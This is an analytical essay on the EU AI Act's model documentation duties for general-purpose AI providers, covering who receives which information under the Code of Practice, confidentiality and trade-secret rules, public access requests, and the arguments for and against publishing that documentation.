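# Public and Confidential Disclosure of Model Documentation under the EU Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI

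## What providers must document and who receives it

The AI Act, formally Regulation (EU) 2024/1689, is the European Union's main law on artificial intelligence. Part of it deals with general-purpose AI models, which can perform a wide range of tasks and which other companies can build into many systems. In its guidelines on the law's scope, the European Commission counts a model as general-purpose if its training took more than 10²³ floating point operations (individual arithmetic steps) and it can generate language, or turn text into images or video. The law's duties for these models fall on the provider, which is the company or body that develops the model, or has it developed, and places it on the EU market.

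Providers have to keep a written record of each model, including its design, its training data, and the computing power and energy that went into it. The Commission's AI Office, which supervises general-purpose models, and the national competent authorities, which supervise AI systems in each member state, can ask for this record. Downstream providers, which are companies that intend to build the model into their own AI systems, get a shorter version. These disclosures are confidential, meaning that a named recipient gets the information and has to protect it. Providers have to publish only one related document, a summary of the training content. Some civil society groups and researchers wanted the fuller record published as well, while providers wanted less detail in it and stronger protection for trade secrets.

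The Act states these duties in a few lines, and a voluntary code, *The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* (2025), gives the detail. The European Commission published it on 10 July 2025, in separately authored chapters on transparency, copyright, and safety and security. A provider that signs the Code, or one or more of its chapters, is a signatory. Signing makes compliance easier to show but does not conclusively prove it, and a provider that does not sign must show the Commission by other adequate means that it complies. The safety chapter applies only to models with systemic risk, the Act's term for large-scale risks from the most capable models. The safety frameworks and model reports it requires are separate from the model documentation and have their own rules.

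Independent experts wrote the Code. The AI Office appointed them as chairs and vice-chairs of four working groups, according to the European Commission's *Commission publishes first draft of General-Purpose Artificial Intelligence Code of Practice* (2024). Around a thousand companies, civil society groups, academics and others commented on the drafts. Working Group 1 handled transparency and copyright, and its transparency drafters were co-chair Nuria Oliver and vice-chair Rishi Bommasani. Oliver's research institute, ELLIS Alicante (2024), announced her appointment, and Euronews (2024) named Bommasani, a Stanford researcher, among the experts.

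### Two duties and an exemption

Article 53(1)(a) requires providers to draw up technical documentation of the model and keep it current, "including its training and testing process and the results of its evaluation" (European Commission, *Article 53*, consolidated text as of July 2026). The AI Office and the national authorities receive this documentation only "upon request". Annex XI lists the minimum contents, "as appropriate to the size and risk profile of the model" (Future of Life Institute, *Annex XI*, from the non-profit's online copy of the Act), so a provider of a small, low-risk model can presumably write less.

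Article 53(1)(b) requires the model's provider to make enough information available for downstream providers to understand what the model can and cannot do and to meet their own obligations under the Act. Downstream providers do not have to wait for a formal procedure to get it. The minimum list in *Annex XII* includes the intended tasks, the licence, the architecture and number of parameters (the numerical values that training adjusts), the maximum size of inputs and outputs, and the type, provenance and curation of the training data. It does not include training compute or energy use.

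Both duties took effect on 2 August 2025, according to the Future of Life Institute's *Article 53*. The Commission's power to demand the documents took effect on 2 August 2026, according to the institute's *Article 91*. So for the first year, providers had to keep records that the Commission could not yet compel them to hand over under Article 91.

Article 53(2) exempts providers of some open models from both duties. The model's licence must be free and open-source and let people access, use, modify and distribute the model. The provider must also have published the parameters, including the weights, and information on the model's architecture and usage. Models with systemic risk do not qualify, even if they meet these conditions. The required publication only partly replaces the documentation, because none of the conditions covers training data, compute or energy. An exempt provider can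 therefore publish a model without keeping a record for the authorities of how much energy its training used. It must still publish a summary of the training content.

### The three measures

The Transparency chapter turns these duties into one commitment with three measures. Under Measure 1.1, a signatory must have completed the model documentation by the time it places the model on the market. The documentation must contain the information listed in the Model Documentation Form, a template at the back of the chapter, but a signatory may record it in its own format. The signatory must also update the documentation when relevant facts change and keep old versions until ten years after the model went on the market.

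Measure 1.2 sets out who receives which information. Signatories must publish contact details, on a website if they have one, so that the AI Office and downstream providers can request access. These details are the only information the chapter commits signatories to making public, and they are not intended for journalists or researchers.

The AI Office can request any part of the documentation, and additional information, under two articles of the Act. The European Commission's *Article 91* requires a request to state its legal basis and purpose, specify the information, set a deadline, and mention the fines for incorrect, incomplete or misleading answers. The European Commission's *Article 75* lets national authorities get information through the AI Office. For example, a market surveillance authority may be investigating a high-risk AI system, such as a recruitment tool, that one company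 has built on another company's model. If the authority has made all appropriate efforts and still cannot get the information it needs about the model, it may send the AI Office a reasoned request. The AI Office then has at most 30 days to supply whatever information it considers relevant.

Oliver and Bommasani's introductory note and the top of the Form both set a tighter limit, under which requests will concern only items "strictly necessary" for the authority's tasks at the time. The limit's legal weight is doubtful. The wording in Measure 1.2 is only "necessary". On a plain reading of Article 91(1), the Commission may request the documentation drawn up under Article 53 as it stands, and the necessity test applies only to additional information. The Code consists of promises by providers, and it is hard to see how it could reduce a power that the Act gives to the Commission.

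Downstream providers receive the items meant for them without having to show a need. They can also request more information if they need it to understand the model's capabilities and limitations for their own integration and to comply with the Act. The signatory must answer within a reasonable time and no later than 14 days after the request, "save for exceptional circumstances". Intellectual property and trade secret protections still apply to this extra information, so a downstream provider may not get everything it asks for.

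Under the last sentence of Measure 1.2, signatories are "encouraged to consider" whether they can publish all or some of what they have documented. This wording does not require them to publish, or even to consider publishing, so a signatory can publish nothing without breaking its commitments.

Measure 1.3 is housekeeping. Signatories check the information for quality and integrity, retain it as evidence of compliance and protect it from unintended alteration.

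### Four items, followed to each audience

The Form has a row for each item, with crosses marking whether it goes to the AI Office, national competent authorities or downstream providers. Many items go to all three, including the model's name, its release date and the acceptable use policy. A few practical items, such as required hardware and software, go only to downstream providers. For sensitive items, the Form often has two versions of the same entry, one precise and one coarse, for different recipients.

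The European Commission's *Model Documentation Form* includes sample figures to show the format. They are used here as a worked example, though they do not describe one real model. In this example, a provider has trained a model with 7.3×10¹⁰ (73 billion) parameters on 1.5×10¹³ tokens, the fragments of words in which developers measure text. Training used 2.4×10²⁵ floating point operations and 1.0×10² megawatt-hours of electricity.

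| Item | AI Office, on request | National authorities, on request through the AI Office | Downstream providers, without a request |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model size | 7.3×10¹⁰ parameters | 50 to 100 billion parameters | 50 to 100 billion parameters |
| Training data | Type, provenance, curation, selection, scope, screening; 1.5×10¹³ tokens | The same descriptions; about 2×10¹³ tokens | Type, provenance and curation; no quantity |
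| Training compute | 2.4×10²⁵ operations | Order of magnitude only: 10²⁵ | Nothing |
| Training energy | 1.0×10² MWh | 1.0×10² MWh | Nothing |

The parameter bands vary in how precisely they disclose a model's size. The band from 50 to 100 billion parameters gives the size to within a factor of two, but the top band covers everything above a trillion, so a national authority or downstream provider would see the same entry for two very large models of quite different sizes. It is also unclear whether a band is legally sufficient, because the minimum list in Annex XII includes "the architecture and number of parameters", and a range counts as a "number" only on a loose reading.

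The training data entries in the downstream column give little detail. The model provider ticks boxes to show where the data came from: web crawling, publicly available datasets, private datasets from third parties, user data, synthetic data or other means. A downstream provider can therefore learn that the model provider crawled the web, but not which sites it crawled or how much of the data came from them. The curation entry is a general description with a recommended length of 300 words. Only the authorities can read how the model provider obtained and selected the data, what domains, languages and regions it covers, and what the model provider did to detect illegal content, unlawfully processed personal data and identifiable biases.

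Downstream providers receive neither the compute nor the energy figure, which is consistent with Annex XII. The middle column is odd because national authorities may see only the order of magnitude of the compute, yet they may see the energy figure to the same two significant figures as the AI Office. The two quantities are closely related, and the Form allows a provider to estimate energy from computational resources when it has no measurement. An authority that knows something about the hardware could reverse that calculation to get a rough compute figure, possibly a more precise one than the Form allows it to see. A provider may enter "N/A" for energy if it cannot make an estimate because its compute or hardware supplier has withheld critical information, in which case it should disclose what kind of information is missing.

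### What changed between the drafts

The working groups published three drafts before the final Code, and all three encouraged signatories to consider making their documentation public. The European Commission's *First Draft General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* (2024), of 14 November, does so twice, once in the measure on documentation for the AI Office and once in the measure on documentation for downstream providers. In each, signatories are "encouraged to consider if the listed information can be disclosed" to the public. The European Commission's *Second Draft General-Purpose AI Code of Practice*, of 19 December 2024, merged the two measures and included the sentence once, in the wording used in the final Code of July 2025. The European Commission's *Third Draft of the General-Purpose AI Code of Practice*, of 11 March 2025, also includes the sentence. No draft obliged signatories to publish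 their model documentation.

The drafters changed what the record contains and who receives each part. In the first two drafts, a table marked which items went to the AI Office and national authorities and which went to downstream providers. Both groups were to receive the total number of parameters and the number active when the model runs. By March, the drafters had removed the active count and added a size band beside the exact total. In the final Form, only the AI Office receives the exact total.

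The drafters first expanded the list of data items that providers had to document, then cut it. The November draft required providers to tell both the authorities and downstream providers what fraction of the data came from different sources. In December the drafters limited the fractions to the authorities and added several other items for them: the identifiers of the provider's web crawlers and how these treated robots.txt, the file in which websites tell crawlers what to leave alone; the organisations managing the people who created or annotated data, and the number and location of those people; and the names of any AI models used to generate synthetic data. In March they replaced most of this with a general description of how the provider obtained and selected its data. *EU AI Act*, a comment by Hugging Face, which hosts openly released models, noted at the time that providers would no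 longer have to tell downstream providers about the composition of the training data.

The energy requirements also shrank. The December table listed the owners and locations of the training hardware, the energy mix, the consumption in megawatt-hours and the resulting emissions, all intended for the authorities. From March on, the energy part of the Form kept only the consumption and the method of measuring it, alongside a benchmark of the computation needed to run the model.

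The loss of test results may matter more than any of these. In both 2024 drafts, the authorities' column included a description of the provider's tests and their results, citing Article 53(1)(a). The March Form confined evaluation results to models with systemic risk, and the final Form has no field for them because the documentation specific to those models moved to the safety chapter. Yet Article 53(1)(a) still refers to "the results of its evaluation" and applies to every provider outside the open-source exemption. It is unclear whether a signatory that only fills in the Form has met that part of the article.

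The March 2025 draft also gave the AI Office and national authorities separate columns instead of a shared one. Article 53(1)(a) names both as recipients on request, and the 2024 drafts followed it. Since March 2025, the Code has routed national authorities' requests through the AI Office and included strict-necessity wording. The final text, in July, increased the difference in detail between what the two receive. The March Form had one entry for training compute and one for the number of data points, both to two significant figures. The July Form has two entries for each, with the less precise one for national authorities, and adds a coarse range for training time, also for national authorities.

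Some of the late changes concern deadlines. Downstream providers gained a firmer one when the 14-day limit replaced a promise to act "in a timely manner". The period for keeping old versions of the documentation became shorter, because it now ends ten years after the model's release rather than ten years after its withdrawal from the market, as in the March draft. For a model that stays on the market for five years, the period ends ten years after release instead of fifteen.

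## What the confidentiality rules protect and whom they bind

The AI Act protects trade secrets but does not define them. The EU's definition is in *Directive (EU) 2016/943 of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2016), which member states had to write into their national laws. Before the Directive, protection varied markedly between member states, according to Dubey's *Trade Secret Protection in the European Union* (2026).

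Information must meet three conditions to be a trade secret. It must be secret, meaning not "generally known among or readily accessible to" people who normally deal with that kind of information. It must have commercial value because it is secret. And whoever lawfully controls it must have taken reasonable steps to keep it secret. According to WIPO, the United Nations agency for intellectual property, this wording follows TRIPS, the World Trade Organization's agreement on the subject. Trade secrets are not registered, so a provider that labels a document "trade secret" is only making a claim, which a court can reject.

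An unusual architecture could well qualify as a trade secret. Suppose a provider has found an arrangement of layers that makes its model cheaper to run. Even if each component has appeared in published research, the arrangement can still be secret, because the Directive also covers the "precise configuration and assembly" of known parts. The secrecy has commercial value because rivals would have to pay for their own experiments to find the arrangement. The provider would also need to have restricted access to the design and required its staff to keep it confidential. The protection would end if the provider then described the design in a technical report.

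It is harder to judge whether a parameter count is a trade secret. A rival that learns the number can estimate what the model costs to train and run, but cannot build the model from it. But the definition extends beyond technology. Recital 2 of the Directive mentions customer information, business plans and market research. An unannounced count could therefore qualify if keeping it from competitors has commercial value. It would stop qualifying once it became common knowledge in the field, for instance because outsiders had worked it out independently. Independent discovery is a lawful way to acquire a trade secret, as EUR-Lex's *EU rules on protecting trade secrets* explains.

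An acceptable use policy normally meets none of the three conditions. The provider shows it to users, takes no steps to hide it, and would gain nothing from keeping it secret, since users cannot follow rules they have not seen.

Information that fails this test may still get some protection, because the AI Act also covers "confidential business information". The Act does not define this category, which seems to be wider. An unannounced parameter count with little competitive value might fall within it, but a published policy would not.

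### Article 53(7) and Article 78

Article 53(7) applies the confidentiality obligations of Article 78 to all "information or documentation obtained pursuant to this Article, including trade secrets". This covers both the documentation for authorities and the information for downstream providers. Article 53(7) does not name anyone who must comply, so whom it binds depends on Article 78.

Both provisions have applied since 2 August 2025. *AI Regulation published in the EU official journal* (2024), from KAN, a German body that works on safety standards, lists Article 78 and the chapter on general-purpose models among the exceptions to the Act's general start date of 2 August 2026. The Future of Life Institute's online copy incorrectly gives that general date for Article 78. *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744 of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2026) amended much of the Act in July 2026 but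 left both provisions unchanged.

The main confidentiality duty is in Article 78(1) of the EU AI Act, which binds the Commission, market surveillance authorities, notified bodies (which check some high-risk systems before they go on sale) and "any other natural or legal person involved in the application of this Regulation". They must respect the confidentiality of what they obtain "in carrying out their tasks and activities", in a way that protects intellectual property, confidential business information and trade secrets, including source code. The protected interests also include inspections and audits, public and national security, criminal and administrative proceedings, and classified information.

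The rules protecting business information make an exception for the cases in Article 5 of the trade secrets Directive. These include exercising freedom of expression and information, which covers journalism, and revealing misconduct or illegal activity to protect the general public interest. An official who leaks a document showing that a provider broke the law might therefore have a defence, but one who leaks a model's architecture out of curiosity would not.

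Paragraph 2 binds only authorities. They must request only data that is "strictly necessary" to assess the risk from AI systems and to use their powers. They must also have adequate and effective cybersecurity measures, and delete the data once they no longer need it for its original purpose. The Code's strict-necessity wording probably comes from this paragraph, which gives it a firmer legal basis than a voluntary code could. It remains doubtful, however, how far the paragraph limits requests for the model documentation itself.

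**Paragraph 3** covers information that national authorities exchange in confidence with each other or with the Commission. Nobody may disclose it without first consulting the authority it came from. Where police, border or asylum authorities use certain high-risk systems and disclosure would endanger security, the authority using the system must be consulted too. Neither has to consent, and the company that supplied the information need not be consulted. The paragraph also requires some technical documentation to stay on the premises of police and migration authorities, but only for high-risk systems that they provide themselves.

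Under paragraph 4, authorities can still exchange information and issue warnings, and duties to give information under criminal law still apply. Paragraph 5 lets the Commission and member states share confidential information with regulators in non-EU countries where necessary, if an arrangement with the country guarantees adequate confidentiality.

Critics think these rules favour secrecy too much. A post on Oxford Law Blogs (2025) argues that Article 78 appears balanced but creates a structural imbalance in practice. It quotes the article as providing that confidentiality "must not prevent or hinder effective enforcement", but the article does not contain those words. The closest wording is in paragraph 1, which lists "the effective implementation of this Regulation" among the interests that confidentiality should protect. The actual text therefore gives enforcement a less explicit priority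 over secrecy than the misquotation suggests, which if anything strengthens the critics' case.

### Two duties with different wording

The Act treats trade secrets differently depending on who receives the information. Under Article 53(1)(b), the duty to inform downstream providers is "without prejudice to the need to observe and protect" intellectual property, confidential business information and trade secrets. Article 53(1)(a), which covers documentation for the AI Office and national authorities, contains no such reservation.

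A provider that receives a valid request from the AI Office therefore cannot refuse to describe its architecture on the ground that the design is a trade secret. It must disclose the description and rely on Article 78 to keep it confidential. If the request comes from a downstream provider, the model provider can raise the trade secret objection before disclosing anything.

It is less clear how much the reservation lets a provider leave out, because Annex XII's minimum list includes sensitive items such as the architecture. One workable reading is that the provider must cover every item but may give less detail, as with the Form's size bands.

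The Code of Practice gives signatories less room to withhold trade secrets than the Act does. Measure 1.2 of its *Transparency Chapter* applies the trade secret reservation only to additional information that a downstream provider requests. For items that the Form already marks for downstream providers, the signatory promises delivery subject to "the confidentiality safeguards and conditions" of Articles 53(7) and 78, which govern how recipients treat information. A signatory would have trouble reconciling this commitment with withholding one of these items as a trade secret.

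### An authority shares a form with others

Article 78 allows the AI Office to share part of a completed form it has obtained with a national market surveillance authority, because paragraph 4 preserves exchanges between authorities. The duty of confidentiality also applies to the recipient. Paragraph 1 expressly names market surveillance authorities, and Article 70(5), in the version of the Act published by the Council of the European Union, extends the duty to all national competent authorities. Under the Code, the national authority would see the less detailed entries meant for it.

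Since 2 August 2026, Article 77 has let national bodies that protect fundamental rights, such as equality bodies, ask market surveillance authorities for documentation they need to fulfil their mandates. If an authority investigating a recruitment tool held information about the underlying model, an equality body could have grounds to ask for it. Article 77 also subjects these bodies to the confidentiality duties of Article 78.

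Confidentiality duties clearly bind outside experts. Members of the scientific panel, a group of independent experts who advise the AI Office, have their own duty under Article 68(4) and must publish declarations of interests. Article 78(1) applies directly to an expert whom an authority hires separately, because that expert is "involved in the application" of the Act and obtains the form while carrying out a task.

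In 2026, the European Union added more detailed rules for the AI Office's supervision of certain AI systems, including those that a provider builds on its own general-purpose model. The AI Office may appoint external experts and auditors, must share what they find with the relevant national authorities, and may use the information only for the purposes of the Act. Because these rules apply to systems, a form requested only to supervise a model remains under the general terms of Article 78.

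### A downstream provider wants to publish

In their introductory note to the Transparency chapter, Oliver and Bommasani state that Article 78 prevents a company that has licensed a model from publishing confidential information about its training data, even to reassure the company's own customers. They add that recipients of "any of the information" in the Form must respect its confidentiality and put adequate cybersecurity measures in place.

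The wording of Article 78 supports only part of that. A downstream provider is not the Commission, a market surveillance authority or a notified body, so Article 78 would bind it only as another person "involved in the application" of the Act. The provider could argue that this phrase covers only people who help enforce the law, because the bodies listed before it all do so and the duty concerns information obtained in carrying out "tasks". The EU AI Act's *Recital 167* (2024) gives this reading some support, because it presents confidentiality as a way to ensure "trustful and constructive cooperation of competent authorities", and a company buying access to a model is not part of that cooperation.

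However, Article 53(7) covers everything that anyone obtains under Article 53, and downstream providers are the only recipients of information under point (b). If Article 78 did not bind them, Article 53(7) would not protect that information. This seems the better argument, though a downstream provider could reply that Article 53(7) only refers to existing obligations and does not impose them on anyone new. Downstream providers probably do have a duty to keep genuine secrets, but a court would have to settle the question.

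The claim about cybersecurity is weaker. Paragraph 2 imposes that duty, and the duty to delete, on "the authorities involved in the application of this Regulation", and a software company is not an authority. The Code cannot bind such a company either, because it contains commitments by model providers and their customers have not signed it. In recital 41 of its 2026 amending regulation, the European Union describes codes of practice under the Act as having "limited legal effect".

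A careful model provider will therefore put confidentiality and security terms in its contract. The trade secrets Directive makes it unlawful to disclose a trade secret in breach of a confidentiality agreement, which gives the provider a claim that does not depend on how a court reads Article 78. Without these terms, the provider could also struggle to show that it took reasonable steps to keep the information secret.

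A downstream provider can still repeat anything in the form that the model provider has already published, such as the acceptable use policy and the release date. Once the rules for high-risk systems apply, the downstream provider will also have to explain its own system's capabilities and limitations to the organisations that use that system, and the explanation will have to include some of what it learned about the model.

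### A journalist asks the Commission

*Regulation (EC) No 1049/2001 of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2001) gives the public a right of access to EU institutions' documents. The AI Office is part of the Commission, so the right extends to its files. A journalist does not have to give reasons for requesting a document. The Commission has 15 working days to reply and can take another 15 in exceptional cases.

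The request may fail at once because the Commission does not have the form. The right of access covers documents that the institutions hold, transmit or receive, according to Access Info's *European Union Principles on Access to Parliament, Council and Commission Documents*. Providers hand over their documentation only on request, and the AI Office must delete it when it is no longer needed. A journalist cannot use the Regulation to make the Commission collect a document it does not have. Requests to national authorities fall under national access laws instead.

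If the Commission does have the form, it must refuse access when release would harm the provider's commercial interests, including its intellectual property, unless a public interest in disclosure outweighs that harm. The European Commission (2021) has withheld an entire document on this ground alone. A parallel exception protects inspections, investigations and audits. The Commission normally consults the company that supplied the document before deciding, but it can release the document even if the company objects.

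To withhold a document, the Commission must ordinarily explain how releasing that particular document would cause foreseeable harm. The courts have relaxed this requirement for some kinds of file by accepting a general presumption that disclosure would cause harm. The Court of Justice of the European Union accepted such a presumption for the Commission's state aid files in Case C-139/07 P, and for infringement procedures against member states before they reach court in *Liga para a Protecção da Natureza (LPN) and Republic of Finland* (2013). According to the European Ombudsman, however, the European Central Bank cannot rely on a general presumption for its supervisory work and must justify each refusal by the document's content.

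A model documentation form that the AI Office obtained while investigating a suspected breach resembles an infringement file, while one obtained in routine supervision looks more like the central bank's documents. In routine cases the Commission would have to go through the form item by item and release whatever is harmless. The journalist might then receive the model's name, release date and acceptable use policy, with the architecture and the details of the training data blacked out.

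To get the rest, the journalist would need to show an overriding public interest in disclosure. Applicants have had little success with this argument, and *The Anaemic Existence of the Overriding Public Interest in Disclosure* (Wyatt, 2019) criticises how the Court has interpreted the test. In the *LPN* case, the Court held that general appeals to transparency are not enough and that the applicant must point to specific circumstances. Arguing that the public should know how AI models are trained would therefore probably fail. The journalist would have a stronger case with evidence that a particular model had caused serious harm and that a particular entry would help to explain it.

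The argument did succeed in Case C-588/21 P, in which two non-profit groups sought four harmonised standards, technical specifications that companies use to show that products meet EU rules. LexisNexis' *CJEU* (2024) reports that the public interest prevailed because such standards can be mandatory or create a presumption that a product complies with the law. People need to be able to read the rules that apply to them. That reasoning would be hard to apply to a completed form, which describes one company's product and sets no rules for anyone else.

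### A provider publishes its own form

Articles 53(7) and 78 do not stop a provider from publishing its own documentation, because both restrict people who have obtained information from someone else. The Trade Secrets Directive does not prevent this either. It protects the holder of a secret against others acquiring, using or disclosing it without consent, and the holder remains free to disclose it.

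The provider may owe confidentiality to others. A contract with a data supplier might forbid the provider from describing a licensed dataset, and data protection law limits what it may publish about individuals. These are reasons to remove particular entries, but they would not affect most of the form.

Published information permanently loses trade secret protection, because information that competitors can readily find no longer meets the first condition of the trade secret test. But a provider can decide item by item what to publish. It could publish its energy use and keep its architecture secret, and the architecture would remain protected. The confidentiality rules therefore do not explain why a signatory leaves its whole form unpublished, even for the items that are trade secrets.

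## The arguments for and against publication

No draft of the Code required signatories to publish their model documentation, so few people argued directly for or against requiring it. Supporters of openness mostly wanted downstream providers and the public to get more information. Companies mostly objected to how much detail they would have to give authorities and customers in confidence. Many of these arguments also apply to publication, though some apply much better than others.

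### The case for publication

Hugging Face made the most direct request for publication in its comment of 13 March 2025 on the third draft. In its view, "a stronger commitment to public disclosure" would be much better for innovation and fair competition, and also for governance and the safety of the public. Hugging Face spent only one sentence on this request, and most of the comment's reasoning concerns downstream providers.

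A downstream provider needs to know in which settings it can safely use a model and what further tests or safeguards to add. Hugging Face argued that knowing this depends partly on information about how the model provider handled personal and prohibited data, on its evaluations and on energy figures. The March draft reserved all of this information for authorities, as the December draft had already done with the energy figures.

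Later research supports the worry about missing information. *On the Challenges of Using LLMs in High-Risk AI Recruitment* (Punzi, Tramacere et al., 2026) presents guiding questions, developed with an Italian bank, for companies that build recruitment systems on another company's model. These companies are responsible for their systems' compliance with the Act, but the model provider holds some of the evidence they need. The missing information also affects employers who have to oversee the system and applicants it ranks.

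But this argument supports telling downstream providers more, which doesn't require publication. A recruitment company that reads evaluation results under a confidentiality agreement can use the model as safely as one that finds them on a website. The case for publication also depends on outsiders catching problems that the provider, its customers and the AI Office miss. Hugging Face made a similar point when it wrote that, among open systems, the more transparent ones make robust and verifiable research possible. This is plausible for test results, which researchers can try to reproduce. However, the final Form has no field for evaluation results, so publishing a completed form would not supply them.

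Hugging Face also wanted downstream providers to know the composition of the training data, so that they could test a model without worrying about contamination. Contamination occurs when the training data contains the test questions, which lets a model score well by recalling the answers. *The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (Wan, Klyman and colleagues, 2025) found that none of 13 companies adequately disclosed how much their training data overlapped with their tests. But the early drafts asked only for a breakdown of the data by source, which would rarely show whether the data contained a particular test.

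According to the competition argument, a developer that describes its training data may attract legal scrutiny that a silent rival avoids, so even developers who would like to document their data hold back. Requiring every developer to disclose would remove this disadvantage. A voluntary code cannot do this, because companies can decline to sign, as Meta did according to The Decoder's *Google agrees to sign the EU's General Purpose AI Code of Practice*. The Act binds everyone, and it partly solves the problem by requiring a public summary of training content. Hugging Face welcomed the summary for this reason.

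The Center for AI and Digital Policy (CAIDP), an advocacy group that took part in three of the working groups, complained that the third draft required providers to disclose only "contact details" and made any meaningful information optional. That was accurate about what the chapter would give the public, but it left out the documentation for authorities and downstream providers. CAIDP recommended replacing "signatories are encouraged" with "signatories commit to" in the Code. It may have wanted a duty to publish, but the relevant sentence only encourages signatories to *consider* publishing, so the new wording would only have committed them to considering it. In its comments on the first draft, CAIDP had asked for mandatory disclosure of how providers select and collect data, without specifying who should receive it.

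The European consumer organisation BEUC also named transparency as a main concern in *Feedback to third draft of the AI Act’s Code of Practice* (2025). It welcomed the rule that providers keep the Form for ten years after withdrawing a model, but the drafters shortened that period in July.

All these requests assume that companies will not disclose enough unless someone makes them. The Software & Information Industry Association (SIIA), a trade body, was more hopeful. In its *Multi-stakeholder Consultation on Trustworthy General Purpose AI* (2024), submitted before the first draft appeared, it argued that many leading providers already want to advance good practice because this helps customers adopt and trust their models.

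The Index gives SIIA some support. The three companies with the highest scores, IBM, Writer and AI21 Labs, all sell mainly to businesses, and consumer-focused companies were considerably less open. The average score fell from 58 out of 100 in 2024 to 40 in 2025, but the researchers had changed their indicators and added companies, so the fall may overstate or understate the real change. Wan and colleagues, who include the Code's vice-chair Rishi Bommasani, do not expect market forces to increase transparency on many of the most opaque topics.

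### The companies' objections

Most of the industry case comes from four papers in the German lobby register, which publishes documents that companies send to ministries and members of parliament. Google Germany submitted two of them in February 2025 (Lobbyregister, *Erarbeitung von Sicherheitsstandards für KI-Modelle und Sicherstellung von internationaler Harmonisierung*, 2025). They are a two-page *Summary of the AI Act Code of Practice* and *Position Paper on v2 of the draft GPAI Code*, a joint paper by several unnamed model providers.

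Microsoft's German subsidiary submitted the remaining two papers, according to Lobbyregister's *EU Verordnung zur Festlegung harmonisierter Vorschriften für künstliche Intelligenz (KI Verordnung)* (2025). The subsidiary sent *Key opportunities for improvement in the EU AI Act’s second draft* in February and *Key Considerations on the third draft of the GPAI Code of Practice* in April. The April paper addresses the third draft, and the other three papers address the second.

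None of the four responds to a proposal to publish the model documentation. The joint paper's objection to public transparency concerns Commitment 21, which was one of the duties for models with systemic risk. Google complained about public transparency together with reports due every six months, which suggests that it was also referring to safety documents. The detailed complaints about model documentation concern what authorities or downstream providers would receive.

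The companies argued that some entries would reveal trade secrets without helping regulators much. As examples, the joint paper lists parameter counts, individual training stages, and the ways an architecture departs from standard practice. Microsoft's February paper lists the last two, and in April Microsoft added the methods and models used to generate synthetic data.

Trade secrecy is a fairly weak objection to confidential disclosure, since Article 78 requires the authorities to protect the information they obtain. It is a much stronger objection to publication, which would permanently end a secret's protection, but only for entries that really are trade secrets. The joint paper applies the objection too broadly when it proposes that providers replace their test results with a general statement about testing, because Article 53(1)(a) expressly includes evaluation results in the information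 authorities can request.

IBM's record suggests that a company can publish a great deal and stay in business. Wan and colleagues gave IBM 95 out of 100, the highest score in the Index's history. But IBM's example is limited evidence about companies such as OpenAI or Anthropic, which depend far more on having the most capable model and may have more to lose by publishing.

The clearest security argument, made in the joint paper, is that disclosing the location of data centres could expose them to physical and cyber attacks. The argument is good, but the drafters removed the location of training hardware from the documentation in March 2025. Google also claimed that disclosing parameter counts and energy use would create vulnerabilities. It did not explain how an attacker would use this information, and a hacker would learn very little from the total electricity consumed by a training run.

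*Bridging the Global Divide in AI Regulation* (2023) raises the concern that an overly detailed description of a model could make adversarial attacks easier. The risk depends on the entry. The March Form recommends 20 words for the general description of the architecture, which is too little to help many attackers. It recommends 300 words on how the provider dealt with illegal and harmful content in the training data, and a precise answer might help someone find gaps in the filtering. That would be a reason to withhold or shorten that entry.

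The companies' point about misreading applies even to information that nobody needs to keep secret. The joint paper and Microsoft's February paper note that developers have no standard method for measuring the computation a model needs to run, and the joint paper says the same of energy. One provider might count failed training runs and another might leave them out, so their figures would differ even if their models used the same amount of electricity, and readers could draw the wrong conclusion.

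*Typical-query energy figures mislead institutional AI electricity demand* (2026) supports the premise that energy comparisons between models are meaningful only if the figures come with details such as the task, the hardware and the quality of the output. It does not support the conclusion, because it recommends that providers routinely disclose figures that others can verify. The paper covers the energy needed to run models, while the Form's energy entry covers training, but the same reasoning applies to both.

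When developers withhold the figures, people make their own estimates, which can also be wrong. *From Global Benchmarks to Local Evaluations* (2026), a comparison of models for the German public sector, cautions against relying on its energy estimates for proprietary models because their parameter counts are undisclosed. *Misinformation by Omission* (2025) found that models without any environmental disclosure accounted for 84% of language model use, measured in tokens.

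The drafters also had a partial remedy for misreading. The Form has a field for the measurement method beside the energy figure, and the third draft committed signatories to follow any common methods the European Commission adopted under Article 53(5). The risk of misreading is therefore a good reason to publish the method with the number, and perhaps to wait for a standard before ranking models, but a poor reason to keep the number secret indefinitely.

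Finally, the companies argued that parts of the documentation went beyond the Act. In April, Microsoft asked the drafters to remove the benchmark of the computation needed to run a model, because the Act's provision on computation covers only development. The drafters kept it. Microsoft was right about that provision, but Annex XI separately requires the known or estimated energy consumption "of the model", without limiting this to training, and the benchmark could help to estimate it.

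### Did publication have a legal basis?

The dispute over what the Act allows peaked in July 2025, over safety documents. The Commission and the Code's chairs presented the final changes at an online meeting on 3 July. The next day, a coalition of civil society groups and academics sent them a joint letter, which the European Writers' Council published under the title *Code of Practice* (2025). The coalition protested against the deletion of public transparency provisions and said it had heard at the meeting that these had "no legal basis in the AI Act". The letter addresses both Commission officials and the independent chairs as "you", so it does not show which of them took that view.

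The letter defends the publication of safety frameworks and model reports. MLex's *Civil society, academics ask to enhance transparency in EU code* (2025) also describes it as a plea for openness about risk management. The coalition asked for a return to the second or third draft, which would not have affected the model documentation, because publishing it was optional in every version.

Several members of the European Parliament made a similar protest. *AI Act code of practice draws 'great concern' from EU lawmakers* (Bertuzzi, 2025) reported their written questions about the "last-minute removal" of public transparency, and *European Commission receives final version of General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* (Andrews) names Brando Benifei and Axel Voss among the members. For the same reason, they were almost certainly not referring to the model documentation.

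The coalition's legal arguments are still worth testing against the model documentation, because any proposal to require its publication would face the same objection.

Article 1 sets out the Act's purpose, which includes promoting trustworthy AI and protecting health, safety and fundamental rights. The coalition argued that AI cannot be trustworthy without transparency. But its quotation of Article 1 omits the opening aim of improving the functioning of the internal market, which Punzi and colleagues include in their summary. Companies can just as easily cite the article's aim of supporting innovation. A purpose clause can help a court interpret an unclear duty, but it does not create new duties.

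Article 95 does not apply to the Code of Practice, though the coalition cited it as stating that codes "shall include" elements of the EU's ethical guidelines and the promotion of AI literacy. Article 95 governs codes of *conduct*, through which companies voluntarily apply certain requirements to AI systems. The Code of Practice covers general-purpose models and is based on Article 56. Even for codes of conduct, Article 95 lists these elements only as examples of what a code might contain.

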